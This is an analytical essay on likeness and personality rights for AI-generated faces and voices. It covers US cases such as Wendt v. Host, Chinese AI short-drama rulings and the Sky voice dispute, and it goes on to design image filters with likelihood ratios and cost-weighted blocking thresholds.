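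The conflict with copyright soon became a practical problem. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger had played Norm and Cliff, two regulars at the bar in the television comedy *Cheers*. The company Host International opened airport bars that imitated the programme's set and included two life-sized talking robots. One robot was overweight and the other wore a postman's uniform, like Cliff. They were named "Hank" and "Bob", according to ABC News' *Norm and Cliff Fight Cheers Robots*. Host had licensed the characters from the copyright owner, Paramount, as a commentary on FindLaw explains, but it did not have the actors' permission.

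The trial judge compared photographs of the actors with photographs of the robots, found no resemblance and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in 1995 (Busch, *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*). The judge ruled against the actors again, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 1997. Unlike White, the actors could take both their statutory and common-law claims to trial (LexPlug, *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*). The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

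Kozinski had warned of this in 1993, writing that nobody can make a mock *Star Wars* without a mock Han Solo, which means a mock Harrison Ford. The actor Adam West had already sued over a commercial with a Batman-like character, although the advertiser had a licence from the owner of the Batman copyright. If an actor can object whenever a character brings him to mind, the copyright owner can't license the character without the actor's consent.

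Separating the actor from the character is hardest when only one actor has played the role, as with Wendt's Norm and Ratzenberger's Cliff. Several actors have played Batman, so a man in the costume need not evoke any particular one of them, unless he also has West's voice or mannerisms. An actor's claim is strongest when the copy includes something of the actor's own, such as Wendt's build. The postman's uniform came with Ratzenberger's role, so a robot with the uniform and a quite different face would be a copy of Cliff, and Paramount should probably be able to license that.

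### What a face score can't see

In his first ruling, the trial judge in the *Cheers* case compared pictures of the actors with pictures of the robots, roughly as a face-recognition filter would, and looked no further when they did not match. The appeal court thought this was not enough to end the case.

A filter would miss most of the other examples too. It would find no face to score on Samsung's robot, on the invented conjuror's robot, or in the words "Here's Johnny" on a toilet. Motschenbacher's car had a driver, but his features were not visible. In a video of an invented woman singing with Hedwig's imitation of Midler's voice, the filter would check the woman's face and find nothing wrong.

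A voice-recognition model could compare the singing with Midler's recordings, but, as with face scores, a deliberate imitator and a singer whose natural voice happens to sound like Midler's could get the same score. Noonan's ruling covers the imitator but not the other singer. The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice, which many listeners thought resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's, was partly about whether the resemblance was deliberate.

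A company could instead look for combinations of cues. Suppose users of an image generator make a million pictures in a day, and 200 of those pictures are meant to evoke White. The company tries three rules, with these hypothetical results.

| The filter blocks any picture with | Pictures blocked | Of those, meant to evoke White | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blond figure in a gown and large jewellery | 20,000 | 190 | 10 |
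| The same figure beside a board of letters | 400 | 170 | 30 |
| The same figure on the set of *Wheel of Fortune* | 180 | 150 | 50 |

Under the first rule, more than 99% of the blocks are mistakes, and the people affected include anyone who wants a picture of a blond opera singer or a guest at a ball. Under the last rule, five blocks in six are correct, but the filter misses a quarter of the pictures it is meant to catch. The missed pictures might include the bare metal robot, which has no wig or gown but probably still identifies White.

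To catch the bare robot as well, the company would have to list every combination of cues that is enough to identify her. Six cues can form 63 combinations (2⁶ − 1), so for a protected list of 10,000 people with six cues each, the company would have to consider 630,000 combinations. Many would be ambiguous. For example, "Here's Johnny" evokes both Carson and Jack Nicholson, who says it in *The Shining*.

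OpenAI could avoid the list by asking a model that takes in both text and images, such as its safety reasoning monitor, whom a picture brings to mind. A current model would probably name White if it saw Samsung's advertisement, and it might recognise combinations that nobody at the company had thought of. OpenAI has not published a test of its monitor on pictures like this. The 2026 study that tested generators with descriptions of Daniel Craig is not a substitute, because those descriptions included no props or setting to identify him.

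Better recognition would not solve the problem Kozinski identified, and could make it worse, because the more information a model has about people, the more of them it can link to a picture. It might link Armstrong to any astronaut on the moon, and West to a man in a Batman costume at a children's party. If the filter blocked every picture that the model could link to somebody, users would lose much of what they ask for, including whole professions and film genres.

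A narrower test would be whether the cues fit anyone else. This is close to Goodwin's reasoning, and it would allow the astronaut and probably the man at the bar, since several actors have played spies in dinner jackets. Kennedy's stricter test in the Carson case is whether anyone would be likely to produce the combination without copying. A red car passes easily, but adding a white pinstripe and an oval number patch would make it fail, even if the number is wrong.

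A filter runs before the picture is used, so even one that applied these tests perfectly could not take the picture's purpose into account. One user might put White's robot on a birthday card for a friend who loves game shows, while another might put the same picture in an advertisement for televisions. Goodwin's ruling is about the second use.

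## Coincidence or copying: what the maker can prove

Samsung could hardly claim that its robot resembled Vanna White by accident. In March 2026, a Beijing court disclosed a ruling against a production company that had tried that defense. An actress had seen her face on a character in one of the company's short dramas, cheap serials for phones with episodes of a few minutes. The company replied that it had never asked for her face and that the likeness was a coincidence.

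### The "pretty journalist"

*Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that the face appeared in two segments of a 44-episode drama. Viewers thought the actress had taken part and discussed it online. She sued the production company and the company that had shown the drama on its platform.

Cao's *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (2026) gives more of the defence. The production company said it had used only prompts like "pretty journalist" and that the resemblance was "statistically probable". It also argued that it had done no harm because it had removed the segment soon after she complained. The platform company said it had bought the distribution rights lawfully and had no part in making the drama. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against both companies and ordered them to apologise publicly and compensate her.

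The judge, Zhao Qi, applied China's Civil Code, whose Article 1018 defines a portrait as an external image by which people can recognise a particular person (quoted in 陈, 2026, *“赵丽颖起诉红果短剧”，引关注*). Zhao held that a generated face may differ slightly from the original and still infringe, if the public can recognise the person and that person has not given permission. The strong resemblance and the comments naming the actress met the recognition test.

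The court had asked for a demonstration of how the drama was made. The companies failed to give one because of technical and account problems, and Zhao treated the claim of coincidence as unsupported.

A producer who proved that a likeness was a coincidence would still lose if recognition is enough by itself, but might win if the ruling also depended on the failure of proof. The court did not have to choose between these readings because this producer had not proved a coincidence. Zhao's statement of the recognition test contains no exception for accidents, so the reading that recognition is enough fits her words better.

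The court also found that the two segments used face-swapping, which means replacing one face in a video with another. That finding alone does not show that somebody copied the actress, because a producer can also generate an invented face and swap it onto a performer.

*下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a lawsuit that the actress Dilraba Dilmurat brought over a face used in a drama. The drama's makers submitted a record of their work. They had used a language model to write an English prompt for a "pretty journalist", generated a batch of faces, chosen one and put it on the drama's actress. The court still ruled for Dilraba, because the face was very similar to hers and social media comments showed that the public recognised her.

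市象 names the Hangzhou Internet Court, but the details overlap so much with the Beijing dispute that this may be the same case with the court misidentified. If the Hangzhou case is separate, it is better evidence for the stricter reading, because its producer did document an innocent process and lost.

Both accounts rely on viewers' comments, which courts may consider, according to an intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026). Comments are convenient but not very good evidence. They prove that some viewers recognised the actress, but people who saw only a journalist had no reason to comment. Once one viewer has named her, others may see a likeness they would otherwise have missed.

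A generated image can count as a real person even if only a small group recognises them. In Cheng v. Sun, one of the Beijing court's model cases, a member of a chat group used AI to turn another member's profile photograph into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes. *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases* (Davidson and Ng, 2026) reports that recognition by the other members was enough. The maker could not claim the resemblance was a coincidence, because the picture was made from the photograph.

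### How probable is a coincidence?

The producer's phrase "statistically probable" is true in one sense, because a face compared with a long enough list will match somebody by chance. Chinese producers also make a great many faces. DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考* cites an estimate of 221,900 new AI and animated dramas on the video service Douyin in the first half of 2026. So some of the producers that stars accuse of copying are probably innocent.

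Suppose, using invented figures, that in 200 of 10,000 dramas the producer copied the lead's face from a star, and that viewers recognise the star in 180 of them. The other 9,800 have invented leads, and 1% of these, or 98, look like some star by chance. Viewers then recognise a star in 278 dramas, and in 35% of those the likeness is a coincidence. If producers had copied a star in only 50 dramas, coincidences would outnumber recognisable copies by more than two to one at the same rates. No court knows the true share of copiers, so the likeness alone can't settle whether a producer copied a star.

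A producer's failure to demonstrate its process is further evidence of copying, but its strength depends on how easily an honest producer could have succeeded. If 70% of the 98 innocent producers in the earlier example can reproduce their work and only 5% of the 180 copiers can fake it, then about 29 innocent producers and 171 copiers fail. Copiers make up 85% of those who fail, compared with 65% of all producers before the test.

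But suppose accounts expire and services retire old models, so that only 20% of innocent producers can reproduce anything. Then 78 of them fail too, the figure is 69%, and the test has added almost nothing. "Technical and account issues" could happen to anybody, although a film company has good reason to keep its files.

A producer can also deliberately choose a face whose resemblance to a star is accidental. If each invented face has a 1% chance of resembling some star, a batch of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one that does. Dilraba's opponents said that they selected one face from a batch. Even if their prompt was innocent, they could have chosen that face because it looked like her.

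### Faces that drift

Besides chance and deliberate copying, identity leakage could explain a likeness that the producer never asked for.

Makers of AI dramas complain of something like this. Qin Zijian, a producer, told 新民周刊 (2026), a Shanghai news magazine, that a generated lead sometimes came to look like a star halfway through production, and the drama then failed review. Another producer, whom 市象 calls Ziming, had a licence to use his male lead's face and supplied proper reference pictures, but in several shots the lead still looked strikingly like the actor Xiao Zhan.

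Ziming thinks the reference pictures lose influence when the prompt includes a difficult movement, a change of light or a hand across the face. He suggests that the model then looks up film and television footage to fill in an angle the pictures don't cover. Video models don't normally look up footage, but they have learned from a great deal of it. The prompt guide for Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, lists a face that changes mid-video as a typical fault and attributes it to mixed reference pictures and faces that are too small in the frame.

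Those causes explain why the model loses the lead's face, but not why the new face looks like Xiao Zhan's. The model may have learned his face especially well, or the producers may be noticing only some of the changes. If the lead came to resemble an unknown person, the producers would treat it as a continuity error, because no filter or fan would identify that person.

Licensing faces seems to reduce warnings. Ziming said that his became much rarer after he began buying licensed faces, usually for between a few hundred and about 1,000 yuan per person for each drama. A typical drama of fairly good quality has a total budget of 30,000 to 50,000 yuan. He considered buying the face of an ordinary person who resembled a star, but staff at the platform he works with advised against it. A broker told 市象 that such faces cost noticeably more. A buyer who pays that premium is paying for the resemblance,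 which is evidence of intent.

### What a generation record can show

An honest producer would want to prove how it made a face. Most image generators turn random noise into a picture in steps, and a number called the seed determines the noise. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, or very nearly, so a court can check the producer's account by generating the picture again.

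Reproducing a picture is easiest with a generator that people can run on their own computers. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* describes Li v. Liu, a copyright case over a picture made with Stable Diffusion. An inspection in court showed that changing individual prompt words or settings changed the result. An online service may have since replaced its model, in which case even complete notes will not reproduce the picture.

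| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether the maker named or described the person | Whether the model links a harmless phrase with her face |
| Reference pictures | Which pictures steered the result | Where those pictures came from |
| Seed, settings and model version | That these inputs really give this picture | Why the model draws this face |
| Rejected pictures | How many other faces the maker could have used | Why the maker chose this one |
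| The online service's own logs | That the maker did not invent the history later | Any work the maker did with other tools |

A dishonest producer could type in a star's name, get her picture and later show the court a harmless prompt. Running that prompt with the recorded seed would expose the lie, because it would give a different face. But the producer could instead make a picture of the star with one tool, then upload it to another as the reference for an "original character". The second tool's log would contain no name or photograph, and rerunning the job from that log would reproduce the face. A record is therefore useful only if it goes back to the first picture.

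Shared templates cause the same difficulty even when nobody is dishonest. In October 2026, Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama platform, announced that it had acted against 20,426 dramas it considered poor or repetitive. According to 凤凰网科技's *红果短剧处置2万余部低质同质化作品* (2026), one target was the bulk reuse of a single face model, which gave characters in different dramas the same face. Each producer could truthfully show where it got the template without knowing whose photographs had gone into it.

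Even a complete and honest record is not enough if the model has memorised a face. Suppose the Beijing producer had reproduced its journalist perfectly from a prompt that named nobody. That would have been good evidence that the producer had not asked for the actress, but it would not have shown whether the model had learned "pretty journalist" partly from her publicity stills.

The producer could test its claim of coincidence by running the prompt 10,000 times with different seeds. If the actress's face appeared in 300 of the pictures, but hardly ever in pictures of pretty doctors or pretty lawyers, the model would clearly associate the phrase with a face like hers. That result would help to clear the producer of intent, but it would also be evidence against coincidence. If her face appeared only once, either chance or deliberate selection could reasonably explain the likeness.

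Neither result proves where the model got the face. A generator that tends to produce conventionally beautiful faces might often produce ones like hers without having learned from her pictures. To find out, somebody would have to search the training data, and ideally retrain the model without her pictures and check whether it still produces the face. Retraining a large model would be far too expensive for one lawsuit. Usually only the company that built the model would have the training data, so an ordinary producer couldn't rule out memorisation even if a court required it.

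### Who has to produce the evidence

A good argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker is that the actress has only the finished drama, while the producer has, or could have kept, the prompts and reference pictures. Ms Feng could not get the original instructions once the production company refused to show them.

The argument depends on who has access to the evidence, so it does not always favour the person complaining. In another Beijing case, a platform hid a user's 200-word post about learning to drive and banned him for a day because its software had classified the text as AI-generated. He said he had written it himself. China IP Law Update reports that the court expected the platform to give a reasonable explanation of its decision, particularly when the user could not reasonably be expected to have evidence of how he had written the post. Someone who makes one picture for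 a birthday card is in much the same position and shouldn't lose a dispute because they kept no log.

Hongguo put the burden of proof on the producer in the dispute over *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, a popular AI drama. In March 2026, a model known online as Qihai and a blogger who styles traditional Chinese dress each complained that a character looked very much like her. Hongguo removed the drama and suspended the producer's uploads for 15 days. According to Cao, it did so because there was insufficient proof that the producer had followed the rules on facial imagery. Hongguo therefore didn't have to establish that anyone had copied the two women.

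The blogger later settled. Qihai sued the makers and the platform's operator, which argued that she was not well known enough for it to recognise her among an enormous number of uploads. The court did not rule at the hearing. The operator's argument is a convincing reason for not stopping the drama before release, because no protected list could include every model in China. It is much weaker once she has written to the platform with her photographs attached.

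In April 2026, Hongguo said it had reviewed 15,000 works and acted against 670 that misused material, according to DoNews. Hongguo's larger figure of 1,718 removals covers dramas that broke any of its rules in the first quarter, according to China Daily's *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026).

On November 17, Hongguo reported that by October it had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 works for suspected misuse of someone's likeness, 99% of them through its own advance checks. 观察者网's *红果短剧：针对肖像侵权问题开展专项治理* (2026) reprints the notice. A free tool that producers can use before release had checked nearly 800,000 items since August and stopped more than 90,000, or about 11%. Hongguo had received more than 1,500 complaints since April and found fairly clear infringement in about 60% of them.

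The complaints figure is the most informative because it implies that about 600 complaints did not involve a clear infringement. Hongguo gave no similar figure for the works it stopped itself. The total of 43,992 counts suspected cases, some of which must be copies and some of which may be chance resemblances or drift. Hongguo also said that blending faces or altering the original pictures had defeated some of its checks, so the filter can miss derived faces while stopping accidental lookalikes.

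Hongguo published the notice a week after a court heard a lawsuit by Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses. She is suing Hongguo's operator, its parent company and an individual. According to 陈, she alleges that dramas on the platform blended her features into their characters and that some used her likeness on their covers. 凤凰网科技's *赵丽颖把红果短剧告了，抖音关联公司也成被告* (2026) cautions that no public court document confirms these details. The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing held the hearing online on November 10. It had published no judgment by November 19, when 三立娛樂星聞's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告* (2026) appeared.

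That report says Zhao is claiming 810,000 yuan from Hongguo and the other defendants, but the sum seems to come from a different lawsuit. 第一现场's *赵丽颖因肖像权纠纷起诉* (2026) attributes it to her case against a company in Henan province that she accuses of selling infringing products.

A platform's own liability may depend on how much it controls. Lin Feiran, a lawyer whom 陈 interviewed, thinks Hongguo may not escape liability by removing a drama after a complaint, because it reviews and releases the dramas it shows. Douyin mainly stores what other people upload, so it has a better chance of avoiding liability that way. The Beijing court took a similar view in March, holding that buying the distribution rights did not excuse the platform company from reviewing the drama.

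On November 9, the day before the hearing, Hongguo began letting producers file evidence of a character's origin before release. DoNews lists the documents Hongguo accepts, including a real person's permission, a licence for an existing character and a copyright registration. This is sensible because records are easier to save at the time than to reconstruct later for a judge. But a copyright certificate doesn't show that the face was created without copying a real person, and Hongguo warned that filing evidence doesn't rule out later claims.

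### A voice like Johansson's

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice raised the same questions about a resemblance between two people. Sky was one of ChatGPT's five voices. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an artificial assistant in the film *Her* (2013). Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she had declined. He approached her agent again in May 2024, two days before OpenAI demonstrated a new version. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her".

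OpenAI said that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it did not name, and that it had never meant to imitate Johansson. It withdrew the voice after Johansson's lawyers wrote to the company. Citing documents and recordings, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson.

The order of events helps OpenAI. Ford's agency hired Midler's imitator only after Midler's manager had refused. If the Post's account is right, OpenAI hired Sky's actress before Johansson turned it down, so it could not have hired her as a replacement. Altman's post suggests that he welcomed the comparison, though he might have meant only that the product resembled the one in the film. It is harder to judge why OpenAI chose this voice. The company said that more than 400 actors had applied, and somebody could have picked one because she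 sounded like Johansson. Notes written during the casting would be better evidence of that than later statements.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the voices. The laboratory used several models to compare Sky's voice with those of about 600 professional actresses, and found that Johansson's was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others were. Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices often scored as more similar than Johansson's. Sky's voice was also slightly higher-pitched and more expressive than Johansson's, which sounded breathier.

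The 98% figure confirms that listeners were not imagining the likeness, but it is weak evidence of copying because about a dozen of the 600 were at least as close to Sky. If Johansson's voice is fairly typical of actresses, it would rank among the closest 2% for about eight out of 400 applicants. And if Sky had sounded most like Hathaway to the public, the newspapers would have asked about Hathaway instead.

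### When the source is the issue

The voice actors in Lehrman v. Lovo were in a stronger position than Johansson. Lehrman and Sage accuse the company Lovo of cloning their voices with AI and selling the clones. Gatto explains in *Voices on Trial* that they had dealt with Lovo directly and had written messages setting out the terms. The dispute is therefore much more about what they agreed to than about whether the voices came from them.

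In 2025, a New York court let several of the actors' claims go ahead, including those for breach of contract and under the state's privacy law, which it read as covering digital clones. The actors easily met the requirement that they be recognisable. At that stage, the judge was deciding only whether their allegations, if true, would support a claim.

Copyright law was less useful to them, even though their case depends on derivation. It protects a particular recording, and a new recording that imitates the voice, however closely, is not a copy of it. The court also dismissed their claim about the use of recordings in training because it was not specific enough, but let them try again. People outside an AI company often have this difficulty, because they may be sure that the company used their work but unable to say how.

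China's highest court considers both training and resemblance. In a September 2026 opinion, which Li summarises, it said that a company may infringe someone's rights if it trains AI on their voice without consent and generates speech that people can recognise as theirs. Using an actress who merely sounds like Johansson would not have met the training condition.

The actress Q'orianka Kilcher, who played Pocahontas in *The New World*, is suing the director James Cameron, his production company Lightstorm, and Disney over Neytiri, the blue-skinned heroine of the *Avatar* films. She alleges that they modeled the character on her facial features without consent, according to OECD's *Actress Sues Over AI-Generated Likeness in 'Avatar' Films*, a short summary in a database of AI incidents. Her claims include misuse of biometric data and a breach of California's law on deepfake pornography.

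Zoe Saldaña performed the role, and most viewers have probably never thought of Kilcher while watching it. If so, comparing faces or surveying audiences would be of limited help to Kilcher. The first film came out in 2009, so the useful records would be dated sketches, sculptures and computer models instead of prompts and seeds. If those records began with her photograph, she could show that the character was derived from it, and the court would then have to decide how much of her face must remain in the finished character.

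A Beijing court, faced with a similar question, treated portrait rights and personal information rights separately. A company took videos by Liao, a blogger who makes films in an ancient Chinese style, and sold them as templates into which users could put another face. The clothes, make-up, movements and lighting remained, but the facial features were someone else's. China IP Law Update reports that Liao's portrait claim failed because the public would identify the person in the new video as someone else, but the personal information claim succeeded because the software had to analyse and use Liao's face to replace it.

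This is almost the reverse of the "pretty journalist" case. Liao could prove derivation but not recognisability, and won under personal data law. The actress, who was recognisable, won under portrait law without direct proof of derivation.

### Does an innocent origin excuse the maker?

Suppose a producer could prove everything that the Beijing company only asserted: that it named nobody, chose the face without thinking of anyone, and used a model trained on no images of the actress. It could then argue that it should not be liable because it took nothing from her and did not intend the likeness.

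This argument is persuasive about blame, but an accidental likeness can still mislead viewers and damage her reputation as much as a copied one. Once she has complained, the producer also knows about the likeness. Anyone who keeps showing the drama after that does so by choice, which isn't excused by the likeness having started as an accident.

Courts can take the difference into account when they choose remedies. A company turned a recording by Yin, a voice actor, into a synthetic voice, which other firms then sold or used. The Beijing court ordered compensation from the company that developed the voice and the one that supplied the recording. It found that the other three firms were not at fault and owed no damages, though one, whose platform offered the voice, still had to apologise.

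On that approach, a producer who proved a coincidence and promptly replaced the face should not have to pay for the period before the complaint. The Beijing company removed its segment quickly, and with better evidence it would have had a good case for owing nothing. Requiring a public apology would also be harsh, since it implies the producer did wrong.

Producers still have to take reasonable care. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports a ruling that people who publish AI-generated material remain responsible for checking its accuracy. That case was about false statements, but the reasoning applies fairly well to faces. A producer can check whether its heroine looks like a famous actress by using a free tool like Hongguo's or asking a few colleagues who watch television. If it doesn't check, it could have avoided the harm even though the resemblance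 is a coincidence.

The same check is useless for somebody like Qihai. No colleague would recognise her, and a tool that could would need photographs of practically everyone. A producer that really did arrive at her face by chance had no reasonable way to avoid it, so its excuse is much stronger, but one that used her pictures could easily have asked her first. For people who aren't famous, then, the case depends almost entirely on whether the image was derived from their pictures, and they are in the worst position to prove that it was.

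The hardest case is an honest producer whose model has memorised a star's face. The producer did nothing wrong, but the face came from the star's pictures, and neither the producer nor the star can inspect the training data. The company that trained the model could, but in the Beijing case the actress sued only the producer and the platform.

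## Choosing a rule: evidence, context and the cost of each error

A court can ask a producer for its prompts and wait months for an answer, but a filter has to decide within seconds, usually with only the prompt, any uploads, the finished picture and a similarity score. From these it can estimate the probability that the picture depicts someone on the protected list, though it can't establish how the picture came to look as it does. The company can decide how high that probability must be before the filter blocks the picture.

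To begin with, say that a picture depicts the film star if it derives from him.

### What a score is worth as evidence

Forensic scientists who compare a face on security footage with a suspect's have to say how strongly the resemblance supports the claim that both images show the same person. Many of them use the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a filter, that is:

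LR = P(score | the picture depicts the star) / P(score | it does not)

Suppose 20% of the pictures that depict the star score about 0.5 against his photograph, and 0.2% of all other pictures do. A score of 0.5 then has an LR of 100. To get the odds that the picture depicts him, the company multiplies the LR by the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the score:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

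The statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for using this formula in forensic science in 1977, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) describes the LR as the logically correct way to interpret evidence under the new international standard for forensic science, which appeared in 2025. The current guidance in England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), warns experts against the "prosecutor's fallacy", which here would be to think that an LR of 100 makes the picture 100 times more likely to depict the star than not. It also tells experts with limited data to give only a range, such as 10 to 100. A company with few test pictures should do the same, and check whether both ends of the range lead to the same decision.

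The likelihood ratio does not depend on how common real depictions are or how much harm they do, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out. Engineers can therefore measure it without settling arguments about values. But they have to measure it again if the pictures change, for example if users learn to alter the star's face just enough to lower the score.

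A score also leaves out how unusual the face is. Suppose a generated man scores 0.5 against each of two actors, one with regular features that thousands of men share and one with a broken nose and a cleft chin. The second match is much better evidence, but a method that uses only the score gives both the same LR. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes the general problem that reducing two faces to one score discards information about what is typical.

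A partial remedy is to compare the generated face with several hundred other people as well, and see how far the actor's score stands out from theirs. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tried this with 600 comparison faces. It made the scores fairer between ethnic groups, but one version gave likelihood ratios above 1 to 4–7% of pairs of different people in real surveillance pictures. A company would therefore have to test any such adjustment before relying on it.

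### Where to put the cut-off

Let p be the probability that the picture depicts the star, C_block the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, and allowing the picture has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It can be right to act on an improbable possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

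The numbers in this example are illustrative. One in 1,000 of a service's pictures of men depicts the star, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The man at the bar gets a score with an LR of 100, which raises the odds to 100 to 999. This means that about 9% of pictures with this score depict the star.

If a miss is 5 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 17%, and the picture passes. Blocking all 1,099 pictures would cause 999 units of harm, while allowing them would cause only 500. If the picture is sexual and a miss is 100 times as harmful, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%, and the filter blocks it. Allowing all the pictures would then cause 10,000 units of harm.

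Now suppose the man wears a white dinner jacket with a green carnation, as the star did in his best-known film, and that this costume is ten times as common in pictures that depict the star as in other pictures. The odds rise to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%, and the filter blocks even the ordinary picture. The costume corresponds to the added circumstances in the Dutch rule on lookalikes.

Evidence can also lower the odds. A user who typed "a man at a bar" and uploaded nothing is less likely to have wanted an image of the star. The results below assume that this makes the odds 20 times lower.

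| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability | Ordinary picture (cut-off 17%) | Sexual picture (cut-off 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | Allow | Allow |
| Face score | 100 to 999 | 9% | Allow | Block |
| Face score and costume | 1,000 to 999 | 50% | Block | Block |
| Face score, costume and an innocent prompt | 50 to 999 | 5% | Allow | Block |

The prior odds should vary with fame. In the tests that included Daniel Craig, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* found that generators produced recognisable versions of more popular subjects 1.7 times as often as they did of less popular ones. For a provincial mayor, the prior odds might be 1 to 999,999. The same likelihood ratio of 100 would then give a probability of 0.01%, and the filter would allow even a sexual picture.

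That would be a bad result if somebody had made the picture from the mayor's photograph. But a generator is unlikely to know the mayor's face, so a true likeness will nearly always start with an uploaded photograph. The company should therefore use much higher prior odds whenever the user uploads a photograph of a face.

### Objections to the calculation

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, both among pictures that depict the star and among those that don't. Suppose the costume appears in 30% of the pictures that depict him and 3% of the rest, which gives the factor of 10. Prompts for a suave spy may produce both the jacket and a face like his, so the costume might appear in 20% of the pictures that have a high face score but don't depict him. Once the company has used the face score, the costume would then multiply the odds by only 30/20, or 1.5. The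 probability that the picture depicts the star would be 13% instead of 50%, and the ordinary picture would pass.

Using several face-recognition models makes the mistake worse. If five models each give a likelihood ratio of 100, multiplying them gives ten billion, though all five results may depend on the same feature, such as the shape of the cheekbones. Elkan reports that methods which assume independence usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but tend to rank cases in the right order. It is therefore sensible to treat the product as a score and use pictures of known origin to find out what probability it corresponds to.

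Even a well-measured LR can be wrong for particular demographic groups, because false match rates differ between groups and one conversion from scores to LRs can't suit them all. Geradts found that a single conversion for simulated surveillance pictures and video gave LRs about twice as high as they should be for the most affected groups and too low for Europeans. The difference between the extremes was about fivefold. The difference was negligible for passport photographs, which is reassuring for sharp portraits but not for small faces in a street scene.

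Weighing the two errors is a more basic difficulty, because nobody can measure whether a miss is 5 or 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. A company might count only lawsuits and lost customers, and so undervalue the harm to people who can't afford a lawyer. The harm from a block also depends on the user, and is much greater for Marta than for the user at the bar.

But a company makes this judgement whenever it chooses a threshold, even if nobody there has thought about how bad each error is. If its filter blocks the man at the bar at 9%, the company is treating a miss as at least ten times as bad as a wrongful block. Stating the ratio lets other people object to it. They don't need to agree on an exact ratio, since anyone who puts it below ten would allow this picture.

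A critic may object that these harms shouldn't be added together, because no number of spoilt birthday invitations could justify a sexual fake of a real woman. The objection has some force, but applying it strictly means treating a miss as infinitely harmful and setting the cut-off at zero, so the filter would block every sexual picture with any chance of showing a real person. That may be acceptable for sexual pictures, but the same rule for ordinary portraits would mean closing the service.

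The last objection is that there may be no true answer for the probability to estimate. Derivation is at least partly a matter of fact, even if nobody can find it out, but recognisability isn't a yes-or-no fact. If 40% of viewers see the star in a picture and 60% don't, it makes little sense to ask whether it "really" depicts him. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) make a related point about statistics in general in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, where they consider "the true distribution of the data" ill-defined and judge predictions against an explicitly chosen model instead.

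A company might estimate the probability of something it could observe, such as at least half of 100 people who know a star's face naming him when they see the picture. A panel could check that prediction. The threshold of half is still a policy choice, and a stricter company could choose a tenth for sexual pictures.

The decision can depend on whether the rule concerns derivation or recognisability. The man at the bar might have a 5% chance of deriving from the star and an 80% chance of passing the panel test. With a 17% cut-off, the filter would allow him under the first rule and block him under the second, so the company has to run the calculation for the harm it is trying to prevent.

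### Simpler rules, and ways to avoid refusing

The table shows how the cost rule and four alternatives would handle cases from earlier sections and one new case, in which someone makes a sexual picture from a photograph of a neighbour who is not on the protected list.

| Approach | The man at the bar | Marta's pirate invitation | The neighbour | The licensed artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Allows him, unless the costume tips the balance | Allows it if her live photographs count as evidence | Blocks it only if the upload counts as evidence | Allows it, since a permitted picture is not a miss |
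| One fixed threshold | Blocks him if he scores above it | Blocks it | Allows it | Blocks it |
| No photorealistic people in sexual pictures | No effect | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| A new face instead of a refusal | Gives the user a different man | Gives her a stranger's face | Removes her face but still makes the picture | Gives the client the wrong person |
| Human review on appeal | Hardly worth an appeal | Allows it after a delay | Does nothing, since the user won't appeal | Allows it after a delay |

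A fixed threshold is easy to explain and check, and doesn't require the company to guess at prior odds. But in the example, blocking an ordinary picture makes sense only once the LR reaches about 200, while blocking a sexual one makes sense at only 10. A single threshold at 50 would wrongly block too many ordinary portraits and let through too many sexual fakes. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of picture would fix most of this, and a small company might reasonably do no more than that.

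A ban on photorealistic people in sexual pictures is the extreme case of the cost rule. If 2% of the sexual pictures that users request would show some real person, listed or not, and a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block all of them without checking any faces. This protects people no list would include, such as a user's neighbour, and requires no face templates. Adults lose lawful pictures of people who don't exist, but that seems a fair trade given how poorly face scores protect private people. The company still needs classifiers for sexual content and photorealism, which also make mistakes.

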